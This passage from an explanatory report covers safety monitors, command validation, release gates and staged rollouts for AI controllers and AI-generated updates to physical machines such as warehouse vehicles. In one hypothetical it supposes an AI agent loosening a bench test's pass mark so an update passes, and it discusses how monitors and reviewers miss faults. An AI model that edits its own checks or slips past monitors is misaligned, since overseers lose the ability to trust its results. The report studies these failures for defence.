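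The monitor also intervened more often than there were injected faults. On the largest circle, with a prediction of 0.5 s, it intervened 80 times, although the researchers had injected at most 30 faults. Some of these interventions may have been repeats during a single fault. At least one intervention in the tests was a false alarm, caused by a sudden jump in the robot's planned path. The published counts do not separate repeats from false alarms. When the robot had one backup on this circle, interventions lasted 3 to 4 s on average, so 50 needless ones would interrupt normal driving for about three minutes in total.

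In all these tests the main controller was a conventional program. The researchers gave control to a neural network, trained on recordings of a person driving the robot, in only three runs, on an outdoor course and without injected faults. Excluding the start and end of the course, the monitor intervened three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The researchers did no runs on the course without the monitor, so the network might have stayed within 1 m anyway.

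### When the safety check uses the learned driver's information

A safety check that trusts nothing from the learned driver can be too cautious because it knows too little. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, set out to fix this in an earlier design for self-driving cars. That design has two separate ways of perceiving obstacles. The learned driver uses a neural network, and a safety layer uses a conventional program that groups laser-scanner points into objects. The second program is simple enough to analyse. It is certain to detect an obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

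height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. Engineers can use this rule to calculate the highest speed at which the car will always detect an obstacle in time to stop. If the learned driver misses the obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a halt.

The safety layer cannot detect lanes on its own, so it may also brake for a car parked in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues let it use the learned driver's lane detection. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and does not respond to anything further away.

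The change was tested in a driving simulator. The learned driver's commands were recorded on an empty road and replayed with an obstacle present, so the car behaved as if the driver had failed to detect the obstacle. Each result comes from ten runs.

| | Learned driver alone | Earlier safety layer | Safety layer with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
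| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Time for the completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

The earlier safety layer prevented every collision but also stopped the car in nine of the ten runs without danger. Adding lane information removed most of those stops. Completed routes still took over 40% longer than with the learned driver alone, partly because that driver exceeded the speed at which the safety layer can guarantee a stop.

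No car got past an obstacle in its own lane, because the simulation ended once the car stopped. Bansal and colleagues' second idea addresses this case by having the safety layer send the missed obstacle's location to the planning software. The planner then proposes a new path, and the safety layer brakes only if that path is also unsafe. The learned driver in the first simulator could not use this information, so the researchers tested the idea separately with a different simulator and planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. No experiment has yet combined both directions of communication in one vehicle.

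The safety guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane information does not weaken it when obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. If lane detection fails, they argue, the car is unsafe with or without the change, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. But their own formulas show that the change does matter when both fail together:

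- earlier safety layer: chance of an unsafe action = p
- with lane information: chance of an unsafe action = p + qr(1 − p)

Let p be the chance that the lane error is dangerous by itself, q the chance that an unnoticed obstacle leads to an unsafe action if nothing intervenes, and r the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. If p is 0.1, q is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the chance of a dangerous outcome rises from 10% to about 50%. Without any safety layer it would be 91%.

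Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is fair if the two failures rarely coincide. But in their test car, one neural network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so glare or dirt could plausibly affect both outputs. A warehouse vehicle with this design might misjudge the edge of its aisle and so classify a pallet straight ahead as being in the next aisle.

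### Flight experience

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, guards a human pilot. It entered service in 2014, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system recovered the aircraft from a steep dive. These were real emergencies, so they are stronger evidence than a laboratory fault.

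The same system could guard a learned controller, but its record with human pilots might not carry over. A conscious pilot normally avoids the ground, so the system seldom has to act. A controller trained to win dogfights might fly close to the limit on every flight. An error in the terrain map that almost never mattered before would then matter much more often.

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test control software. In April 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA announced that these controllers had fought practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. The X-62A has automatic limits that disengage the experimental controller and restore the ordinary flight controls. It also carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off, though DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

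This is encouraging, but the announcement gave no figure for how often the automatic limits intervened. The safety pilots may have had nothing to do because the controllers flew well or because the limits corrected the controllers first. Unlike fixed limits, safety pilots can recognise a danger that no rule covers, but they may also react too slowly or disagree about when to step in.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that chose where a shoebox-sized satellite pointed its sensor. The sensor had to stay within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. As the Sun moved closer to the target direction, the network turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 s it still avoided the Sun but no longer met the pointing goal.

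The network had itself learned to avoid the Sun, so this result does not show that a safety constraint worked. Hobbs and colleagues describe the fixed constraints in their design but leave reporting on how they performed to later work. Their flight results do include a separate warning system, a statistical model that estimates from the network's internal activity whether the network will meet its requirements. The estimate began to fall at about 900 s, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing goal. This could give an operator time to prepare a different plan, but the model does not enforce anything.

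Ground tests that connected the satellite's real processor to a simulation had already caught two other problems. The software calculated its pointing commands incorrectly, and it sent them too often for the satellite to settle between turns. A fixed limit on the angle to the Sun would have exposed these problems only if they caused the sensor to point too close to the Sun.

The design also shows that a constraint can directly limit only what it controls. In this satellite, the network issues target directions, and a lower-level controller turns them into movements. A safety filter that can change only the target directions cannot directly limit the force that the motors apply. Similarly, a warehouse constraint that only checks routes cannot apply the brakes.

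### Checking commands just before they take effect

In 2018 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described an early industrial system in which AI chose cooling settings for several Google data centres and the settings were checked against fixed limits. Two years earlier, AI had only recommended settings, and deciding whether to apply them took operators too much time. The new system applied its own settings, so the limits had to replace some of the operators' checks.

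Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and conditions in the building. The system chose the most efficient option that satisfied the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the command against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched to a neutral state, and operators could take back control at any time.

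DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30%. The operators deliberately set the limits narrower than necessary, giving up some savings for safety. DeepMind did not publish how many commands the limits rejected, so the case is better evidence that such checks are practical than that they prevented accidents.

Cooling changes slowly enough for five-minute decisions, but on an assembly line a command can go out of date in less than a second. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that plans work at an assembly station. The model takes about a second to decide to restart a conveyor, and the command may then wait for a person to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The restart command is still correctly written and within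 every speed limit, but carrying it out could injure the operator.

In their system, each command includes the time of the decision, how long the command remains valid, and the conditions it depends on, such as "the line is running". The researchers tested it with prepared commands rather than the output of a live language model. When they paused the line before a restart command went out, a system with no check released every outdated command, and so did a system that checked only the command's age. Checks that reread the state of the line blocked all the outdated commands and let the valid ones through.

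The controller that maintains the line's state has to make the last check itself, in the same cycle in which it starts the conveyor. If the check instead reads a copy of that state in a database, the operator can still pause the line after the reading and before the conveyor starts. In the tests, such checks missed pauses that came from a few milliseconds to more than 100 ms after the command was submitted.

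An interlock in the controller can miss a pause that has already ended. Suppose the operator pauses the line, changes a part and restarts the line before an old command arrives. The interlock allows the command because the line is running, even though the planner based the command on the line's state before the part changed. D'Agati and colleagues therefore give the state a version number that goes up with every change. If the command was based on version 41, the pause raises the version to 42 and the restart raises it to 43, so the controller refuses the command.

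| Last check before the conveyor starts | Line paused well before the command goes out | Line paused just after the database is read | Pause after the reading, already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the command only | Conveyor starts | Conveyor starts | Conveyor starts |
| Copy of the line's state in a database | Blocked | Conveyor starts | Conveyor starts |
| Interlock in the controller | Blocked | Blocked | Conveyor starts |
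| Version number in the controller | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Version numbers can also block valid commands. If one number covers the whole station, any new sensor reading changes it. For updates that arrive at random, D'Agati and colleagues give the share of valid commands that the check refuses as:

1 − e^(−λΔ)

Here λ is the number of updates per second and Δ is the time between the two readings of the version number. With 100 updates per second and 20 ms between readings, the check would block 86% of valid commands. In some tests, using a station-wide version number blocked every valid command. The solution is to count only changes that affect the command's own conditions. If a command requires a pressure below 250, a change from 200 to 210 should not block it.

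Most of these checks refuse a command when information is missing. That is sensible for a restart but could be disastrous for a command to stop a machine, so the system releases a stop without checking its conditions. It also cancels earlier commands to the same machine that have not yet passed their last check. Emergency stops bypass the system and keep their own certified circuit.

The planner may also omit a condition. When the researchers left out "the line is running", the restart went through after every pause, because the system checked only the conditions declared in the command. Conditions that the operator attached to every restart solved the problem. This is a good reason not to let a language model write the only list of conditions for its own commands. In LoopHIL, the radio experiment described earlier, the power limits likewise applied to every command, independently of the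 model.

D'Agati and colleagues also review recent checks for language-model agents. One converts the model's plan into a fixed set of command types before anything reaches a machine, and another estimates how long a model's approval of an action remains valid. They say such checks usually run in the agent or at a single gateway, and so can have the same gap as a check on a database copy. Their own tests used only software versions of industrial controllers, and their system does not calculate whether a movement will hit someone.

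### When every step is safe but the task is impossible

Suppose the warehouse vehicle has enough charge for 400 m. It has to drive 150 m to collect a pallet and 200 m to the charger, which leaves 50 m to spare. If the AI sends it on a 60 m detour to avoid a busy aisle, it will run out of power 10 m before the charger. The braking rule would allow every metre of the trip, even though the vehicle would end up blocking an aisle.

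Tsai and Hariri tested this kind of failure in a highway simulator. They altered high-level driving commands so that the vehicle skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used too much of its budget. They compared several safety checks over 108 runs each, and three of those checks appear below.

| Safety check | Tasks completed | Runs in which it detected an impossible task | Restricted-area violation rate |
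|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor for driving safety and the task | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The driving-safety monitor made no difference because its rules did not cover checkpoints, restricted areas or the budget. A better version of that monitor would probably make no difference either. Tsai and Hariri also ran a small test with commands from a neural network, with 36 runs for each setup. The network completed 28% of its tasks alone, 25% with the driving-safety monitor and 75% with the task monitor.

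The monitor has to predict far enough ahead to leave time for a correction. The vehicle completed 52% of tasks when the monitor predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four. Predicting further ahead brought almost no improvement.

More than a quarter of the tasks still failed with the task monitor. In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback controller took over but could not prevent the failure. It only slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane, which does not bring it closer to a missed checkpoint. In 24 of the failures the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit, and 21 involved dense traffic. The warehouse vehicle would have a similar problem if its only backup were to brake. When the monitor predicts an empty battery, the backup controller needs to be able to find a shorter route to the charger.

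Tsai and Hariri are among the few who measured needless interventions. In runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of commands that would have worked, and the vehicle completed 83% of its tasks. The eight-step monitor rejected 2%, and the vehicle completed all of them. The six-step version did worse than both, so much of the variation probably comes from the small number of runs. They also give no figure for the same fault-free tasks without a monitor, so we can't tell how many failures the monitor caused.

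### Faults nobody chose and stops nobody needed

When researchers choose which faults to test, those faults usually fall within what the constraint was designed to handle. The cardboard box in Nesti and colleagues' test, for example, was easy for a laser scanner to detect. Choosing faults is still reasonable, because researchers can repeat a reversed steering command or a hidden obstacle exactly, and waiting for a real controller to fail near people would be irresponsible.

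An obstacle higher off the floor could have given a different result. The rover's safety software discards all laser points more than 0.5 m above the floor, because the rover can pass underneath anything higher. If an engineer reused that software on a warehouse vehicle with a tall load, the vehicle would ignore a shelf or a raised fork at the height of the load. A test with boxes on the floor would not reveal this problem.

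Delays also matter less on small, slow machines. In 0.1 s, a rover moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm, while a car at motorway speed travels 3 m. A desk-sized pendulum or a light robot also cannot reproduce the effects of heavy loads, worn brakes and wet floors. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the switching works but weak evidence for the particular limits a larger machine would need.

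Reports of needless interventions over months of service are rarer still. Suppose 50 warehouse vehicles each make 400 trips a day, and the safety monitor needlessly stops one trip in 1,000. That is 20 needless stops a day. A test of ten trips would miss the problem 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the warehouse would need about 3,000 trips in a row without a needless stop, if the trips are independent.

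Warehouse staff who have to restart 20 vehicles a day may stop checking why each one braked. Before giving an AI control, a company can measure how often the monitor would brake needlessly by running it on vehicles with human drivers, with its connection to the brakes disabled. Each time the monitor would have braked, someone checks the recording to see whether there was a danger. Staff can also find dangers the monitor missed by reviewing recordings of times when the driver braked hard and the monitor did not react.

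## How are the checks combined with AI advice in a release decision?

AI advice on a release is often a risk score, an estimate of how likely a change is to cause a fault. The best published figures come from online services, which release far more changes than a maker of warehouse vehicles and so have far more past faults to learn from.

### Risk scores for code changes

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta scores code changes before they go live, to catch those that would cause a severe fault for users while holding back as few others as possible. Meta's baseline was a simple statistical model with about a dozen inputs, such as the size of the change and whether the same file had caused a fault before. The researchers compared it with language models they had trained on past changes. The test data covered three months of 2023 and included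 about 181,000 changes and 305 severe faults.

| Share of changes held back | Severe faults caught by the baseline | Severe faults caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

At the 5% level, the language model caught 1.40 times as many severe faults as the baseline, but it still missed almost three quarters of all severe faults. Most of its warnings were false alarms because severe faults are rare. It would have held back about 9,050 changes to catch 80 faults, or one for every 113 changes. The researchers ranked past changes, so they did not measure how many faults the warnings would have prevented.

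Without training on past faults, the same language model caught only 12.1% at the 5% level, fewer than the baseline. By 2026 Meta trusted its risk scores enough to let some low-risk changes skip human review.

Amazon's streaming service Prime Video blocks all changes during big live broadcasts, even harmless ones. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, propose flagging only the risky changes for a person to review. They tested this on 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused an incident. Their best model caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its warnings were correct. They also asked a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge each change directly. It caught about as many, but only 16% of its warnings were correct, which works out to roughly 620 false alarms, compared with nine for their best model. Newer models may well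 do better.

The 93% figure also depends on how common risky changes are. They made up 5% of the Prime Video data but only about 0.17% of Meta's. With the same error rates at Meta, fewer than a third of the warnings would be correct.

None of this software moves a machine. Meta trained its models on about 855,000 changes, 1,981 of which had caused severe faults. A company that updates its warehouse vehicles once a month makes only 12 releases a year and should have few or no accidents to learn from, so it would have to use a model trained on other software. That model can recognise complicated code or a file with a history of problems, but it would have no data on how long the code takes to run on the vehicle's processor.

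### Averaging, voting and veto

The company has to combine four scores into one decision about whether to release the AI agent's update to the warehouse vehicle's perception software. Each score is on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). An AI risk model gives the update 0.95, and an AI code reviewer gives it 0.90. The update passes every software test, which counts as 1, but on the bench it reacts too slowly and hits the pallet, which counts as 0.

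| Method | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with a pass mark of 0.7 | (0.95 + 0.90 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.71 | Release |
| Majority vote | Three in favour, one against | Release |
| Veto by the bench | One mandatory check failed | Block |

Averaging lets good results in one area make up for a failure in another, even though clean code, for example, does not shorten a stopping distance. In this example, giving the bench more than about 26% of the total weight would bring the average below 0.7, but a company with ten mandatory checks cannot give each of them that much weight.

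Voting works best when the voters measure the same thing independently. If two of three distance sensors read 2 m and the third reads 20 m, the third is probably broken. The four verdicts on the update concern different things, and only the bench measured the real reaction time. Two of the three favourable votes also came from AI systems, which may miss the same problems.

Averages are still useful for ranking. When several models estimate the same risk, a combined score is often better than any single one for choosing which changes to test more. Abreu and colleagues suggest combining their language model with the older statistical model for this reason.

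Vetoes also produce false alarms. If 100 mandatory tests each independently fail a sound version 1% of the time, the gate blocks 63% of sound versions. Engineers will then be tempted to repeat failed tests until they pass. If one pass in three attempts is enough, a version that fails half its runs has a seven in eight chance of release. A company that uses vetoes therefore needs reliable tests and has to set the number of repeats before it sees the results. A sensible rule is that a failure counts until someone finds a fault in the bench that explains it.

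### A veto gate for the warehouse fleet

The gate below gives the bench and the constraints a veto, and lets AI advice make the decision stricter but never more lenient.

```
plan    = mandatory checks + extra tests proposed by the AI
results = run the plan on the exact files to be released

if any mandatory check failed:             BLOCK
if any mandatory result is missing:        HOLD until the check has run
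if any extra test failed:                  SEND TO A PERSON
if the AI risk score is high or missing:   SEND TO A PERSON
otherwise:                                 OFFER FOR SIGN-OFF
```

The mandatory checks include bench tests and release constraints, such as a maximum reaction time. The safety team writes these checks, and the AI agent is not allowed to edit them or their pass marks. The agent can add tests, for example one with a crowded aisle. A failure in an added test goes to a person because the test itself may be wrong. An AI could easily write a test that requires the vehicle to stop from 3 m/s within 1 m, which its brakes cannot do. If the added test is sound, the team can make it mandatory.

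The bench recorded a margin of −0.1 m for the perception update, so the first rule blocks the release before the gate evaluates the AI score of 0.95. The agent can make the software faster, or the engineers can lower the vehicle's top speed to 2.8 m/s, at which it stops in time even with a reaction time of 0.2 s. The slower vehicle counts as a new version, so it has to go through the whole plan again.

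*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate with similar logic that an Italian consulting firm uses. It checks AI systems that answer questions using a company's documents, so a failure means a leaked address or an invented fact rather than a collision. A blocking failure in any test case blocks the whole version. Some failures, such as leaks of personal data, block it even if someone has mistakenly set the relevant check to "observe only".

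The firm's gate also has a rule for missing results. If an AI judge returns an unreadable answer, recording a 0 makes it look like a terrible result, and skipping the case makes the average look better than it is. Zeloni and colleagues send such cases to a person, and missing evidence can never lead to release in their system.

A statistical comparison between the old and new versions can hold a release back, but it cannot override a blocking failure. This order matters because the comparison can miss a worse version. In simulations where the new version was worse, the comparison still let it through in 22 to 35% of cases, compared with 29 to 42% for a simpler method.

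Zeloni and colleagues tested two AI judges on 1,200 answers each, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cheaper model scored 0.60, although all its responses were in the correct format. The better one scored 0.78 overall, but between 0.62 and 0.88 depending on the subject. In this system, AI judges can therefore at first only request a review. They can block a version once they have matched human verdicts on a suitable set of examples, and changing the model cancels that approval. The warehouse company could treat its AI risk score the same way, starting with a few months in which it only records the score and compares it with the bench results.

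### From the bench to the whole fleet

A version that passes the gate has been tested only in the situations on the bench. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) describes how operators of self-driving cars release an update in stages. After replay and simulation, the new software runs on real vehicles without controlling them (shadow mode). It then controls a small group of vehicles, followed by larger groups if nothing goes wrong. The table applies these stages to a fleet of 50 warehouse vehicles.

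| Stage | Software in control | What it can reveal | What stops the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | New, with a simulated vehicle | Slow reactions, a failed installation | Any failed mandatory check |
| Shadow mode | Old | Late or missed detections in the real warehouse | A pallet that the new version detects too late |
| First group of 5 vehicles | New | Common problems in real driving | More hard stops than on the other 45 |
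| Whole fleet | New | Rarer problems | The same signs, over many more trips |

Shadow mode tests the new software on real pallets in real light, which are hard to reproduce on the bench. As in a replay test, the new software's commands have no effect, so engineers have to calculate the stopping distance from its detection distances and reaction times. The reaction times can be misleading if both versions share one processor, since each may slow the other down.

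Updating a small group of vehicles first reveals common faults quickly but is likely to miss rare ones. Five vehicles making 400 trips a day each complete 14,000 trips a week. A fault that appears once in 1,000 trips will show up about twice a day, but one that appears once in 100,000 trips has a 13% chance of appearing in the first week. Across the whole fleet, that rarer fault would appear about every five days, so monitoring has to continue after every vehicle has the update.

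The safety constraints stay on during the trial to protect people, but they can also hide a bad update. If the new software detects pallets late and the braking rule stops the vehicle each time, the first group will have no collisions. The company therefore has to count how often the constraints intervene. Suppose they intervene 35 times in a day on the five updated vehicles and 20 times on five others on similar routes. A difference that large would arise by chance on about one day in 20, which is reason enough to pause the release and look at the recordings.

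If the problem is real, the company returns the vehicles to the old version, which is called a rollback. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend keeping the old version in a second storage area on the vehicle, so that it can switch back without a new download. They also recommend installing and removing code, maps, sensor settings and neural networks as one package. Otherwise a vehicle could have the old perception network and the new camera settings, a combination nobody has tested.

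A rollback takes time because a vehicle has to park before it can change software safely. Until then, only the constraints limit what the faulty version can do. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults, including the one the update was meant to fix. Khare and colleagues, whose bench tests the update process, suggest running such tests automatically every night so that engineers discover any problem with a rollback before they need to use it.

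### Choosing tests when time is short

The gate works only if the mandatory tests have run, and there may not be time for all of them. In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) developed CRISP, a method for choosing which tests to repeat after an update. They tried it on two driver-assistance functions, one that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and one that keeps it in its lane. With seven vehicle models and 22 road scenarios, they had 224 tests, which took 59 hours in simulation, without a hardware bench.

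CRISP first runs the tests where the old version had the smallest margins, since a small loss of performance is most likely to make those fail. For example, if a car must stay at least 20 m behind the vehicle ahead and its smallest gap was 25 m, the margin is 5 m.

CRISP can also skip tests to save more time. If the margins of the different vehicle models in the same scenario are close enough, it runs only the test with the smallest margin and applies the result to all the models. Engineers set the threshold for closeness. The table shows the results at the loosest threshold, where CRISP tests only one vehicle model in each scenario.

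| Change made by the update | Failing tests in the full set | Failing tests that CRISP found | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance keeping: only 10% of braking force | 46 of 133 | 39 | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Distance keeping: shorter gap, weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 22 | 4.0 of 14.9 hours |
| Lane keeping: only 10% of steering | 33 of 91 | 27 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
| Lane keeping: plans fewer steps ahead | 25 of 91 | 8 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |
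| Lane keeping: reacts less to bends ahead | 7 of 91 | 7 | 2.9 of 9.5 hours |

On average, CRISP saved 3.3 hours and found 78.8% of the failing tests. An update to one function needs only that function's tests, not the full 59 hours, so the saving was between a quarter and a third of the time. On the fourth update, however, CRISP missed 17 of 25 failures. The vehicle models had behaved alike before that update but differently after it, so one model could no longer represent the others. With a stricter setting, CRISP found every failure for the two distance-keeping updates and still saved some time.

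A veto gate blocks a release after a single failure, so the eight failures found for the fourth update would have been enough to stop it. But if an engineer fixes the cause of those eight and runs the same short selection again, it may pass while some of the other 17 tests would still fail. A short selection can therefore justify rejecting a version, but passing it is weak evidence for accepting one. These updates also had crude faults, such as cutting a car's braking force to a tenth, which makes many tests fail at once. A subtle fault might affect only one test, which the selection could leave out.

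Changing the order carries no such risk, because every test still runs. CRISP reached its first failure after an average of 3.0 tests, or about 20 minutes, compared with 5.3 tests in random order. An older method, which starts with the tests whose output signals jump most abruptly, averaged 1.6 tests. Bombarda and colleagues prefer CRISP because it finds failures earlier overall. That helps an engineer who wants to understand a fault, but a gate that stops at the first failure would do better with the older method.

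Running the tests with the smallest margins first works well for the warehouse update. An extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.3 m to every emergency stop from 3 m/s, so every such test that the old version passed by less than 0.3 m now fails, and the first tests reveal the fault. If the new network had instead become unable to recognise blue pallets, the old margins would not help find the fault, because the old version may have stopped for blue pallets with plenty of room. An AI can help in such cases by reading the change and proposing tests for what it might affect. It can also put the mandatory tests in a better order, as long as all of them run before release.

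### What authorities ask for

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams and power plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) recommends a sequence much like the one above. It advises operators to start on test equipment, move to more realistic systems that include hardware in the loop, and only then try the AI on the live system. It allows simulated controllers when the test does not involve physical effects.

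The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend involving a person in critical actions and setting fixed thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The advice is voluntary and gives no numbers, such as how many bench tests an operator should run.

Road vehicles have binding rules. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, came into force in January 2021, as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) records. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a software company's guide, it has applied to all newly produced vehicles since July 2024. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the car maker Stellantis, lists several of its requirements:

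- The manufacturer must confirm that the update has gone through adequate verification and validation.
- The vehicle must be able to restore the previous version if an update fails.
- An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it.
- If updating while driving could be unsafe, the vehicle must not be drivable during the update.

The word "adequate" leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer and the approval authority. The United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) amended the regulation, with binding effect from 4 June 2026. The changes concern the identification numbers for approved software, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). These numbers matter because a bench result is worthless if nobody can show that the tested files are the ones in the vehicle. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) allows manufacturers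 to demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits. An auditor therefore learns mainly whether the company has a sound process, and much less about whether a vehicle with a particular update brakes in time.

The UN adopted its first global regulation for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will need rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). These road rules don't apply to a vehicle that never leaves a warehouse, but its maker could adopt most of them.

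### Human sign-off

A person usually makes the final decision, but may simply agree with the AI. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may miss a danger that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run the equipment without it. They give no measurements of how often this happens, so the size of the effect in release decisions is uncertain.

In Meta's figures, only one in 113 changes flagged at the 5% level would have caused a severe fault, so a reviewer who approved every flagged change without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Few people stay careful for long under those conditions.

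A company can test whether reviewers catch faults that the AI misses by adding versions with known faults and favourable AI scores to the review queue, with a lock that prevents their release. If reviewers approve four out of ten, their sign-off adds much less protection than the release process relies on. Asking reviewers to record a verdict before they see the AI score would also show how often the score changes their minds.

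*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) found that engineers at Meta want to know why a change is risky, because they can't act on a risk score alone. The study used the language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each part of its input, to highlight the two most suspicious blocks of code. In changes that had caused real outages, these blocks made up 26% of the changed lines and covered the faulty lines 54% of the time. That is about twice as good as highlighting a quarter of the lines at random, but a reviewer who read only the highlighted code would still miss almost half of the faulty lines.

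Liu and colleagues exclude test files from the highlights because those files rarely cause outages, but this exclusion would be risky in a release gate for machines. If an AI agent loosened a bench test's pass mark from 0.1 s to 0.3 s, the tool would not highlight that line, even though it would be the most important one in the change. This is another reason to keep mandatory tests where the agent cannot edit them.

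For the warehouse update, the most useful page would show the smallest margin in each scenario next to the old version's margin, with a recording of the worst run. It would also show which mandatory tests had not run and how often the constraints had intervened. An ordinary script should fill in these figures from the test records. A language model can then explain them, but if it also produces them, the reviewer cannot notice its mistakes.

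The reviewer also needs to know which results they can override. In the veto gate, a person can reject a version that has passed but cannot release one that has failed. At Meta, managers can let a blocked change through for certain standard reasons, which is reasonable when engineers can reverse a mistake in minutes. For a machine, it is safer to change the rule itself, with a written reason and the approval of someone who is not responsible for the release date.

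### When a strict gate delays a safety fix

Strict gates can cause harm by keeping a dangerous old version in service. Bhattacharjee and Shi argue that long delays are a risk for self-driving cars. They add that rare, large releases are harder to test because engineers cannot easily tell which change caused a fault. A slow gate can make this worse, since changes accumulate while they wait and then go out together.

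The objection can be right, as an example with made-up but plausible numbers shows. Suppose the warehouse vehicles hit a dark pallet once a week, a fix is ready, and the full tests take five days. Waiting for the tests would lead to about 0.7 collisions on average. Suppose also that releasing the fix untested carries a 2% chance of a new fault that causes ten collisions before anyone rolls the fix back. Releasing it untested would lead to 0.2 collisions on average, so with these numbers the company should skip the tests.

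The company usually has a third option, which is to tighten a constraint while the tests run. The old software detects a dark pallet at 1.7 m. The vehicle needs 1.8 m to stop from 3 m/s, but only 1.59 m from 2.8 m/s. Lowering the speed limit by 0.2 m/s therefore prevents these collisions the same day and adds about two seconds to each 100 m. The company then has time to test the fix properly. Bhattacharjee and Shi recount a similar case on a larger scale from 2025, when Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox stopped its service in one city after a collision and resumed once it had released a software fix.

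This works only if engineers have already tested the tighter limit on the bench, because a hurried change to a constraint is also an untested release. The machine must also have a safer way to operate while engineers test the fix.

Companies can also shorten testing by working out which tests a change could affect and running only those. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany is developing automatic methods for this with industry partners, as idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) announced in December. The project has just started and has no results yet. Its hardest cases will probably be indirect effects. Bhattacharjee and Shi give the example of a new network for recognising pedestrians that also changes when its messages reach the planning software. An analysis that treated this as a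 change to recognition alone would skip the timing tests, which the warehouse update failed. Until such methods have a good record, a short set of timing and braking tests should stay mandatory for every update, including urgent ones. Twenty runs at 12 minutes each take four hours.

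## How much does a second check reduce the risk?

Suppose an AI agent submits 1,000 updates for the warehouse vehicles, and 50 of them are unsafe. The AI reviewer misses 10% of the unsafe updates and the bench misses 20%. If either check can stop a release, an unsafe update reaches the fleet only when both miss it. The reviewer alone would let five through. One of those five reaches the fleet if the bench misses 20% of them, and three do if it misses 60%.

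| Result for the 50 unsafe updates | Bench misses 20% of the reviewer's misses | Bench misses 60% of the reviewer's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch the fault | 36 | 38 |
| Only the AI reviewer catches it | 9 | 7 |
| Only the bench catches it | 4 | 2 |
| Both miss it | 1 | 3 |

The bench misses 10 of the 50 unsafe updates in both columns, so its average miss rate is 20% either way. The columns differ in the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the reviewer's misses that the bench misses too:

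P(both miss) = P(reviewer misses) × P(bench misses, given that the reviewer missed)

From the two averages alone, the company can tell only that between zero and five unsafe updates will pass both checks.

Measuring the conditional rate precisely takes many planted faults. Three misses out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The reviewer catches nine out of ten faults, so a team would have to plant about 500 to get 50 that the reviewer misses. Running those 50 on the bench would take only ten hours at 12 minutes each, but a result of 60% would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

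### Why misses cluster

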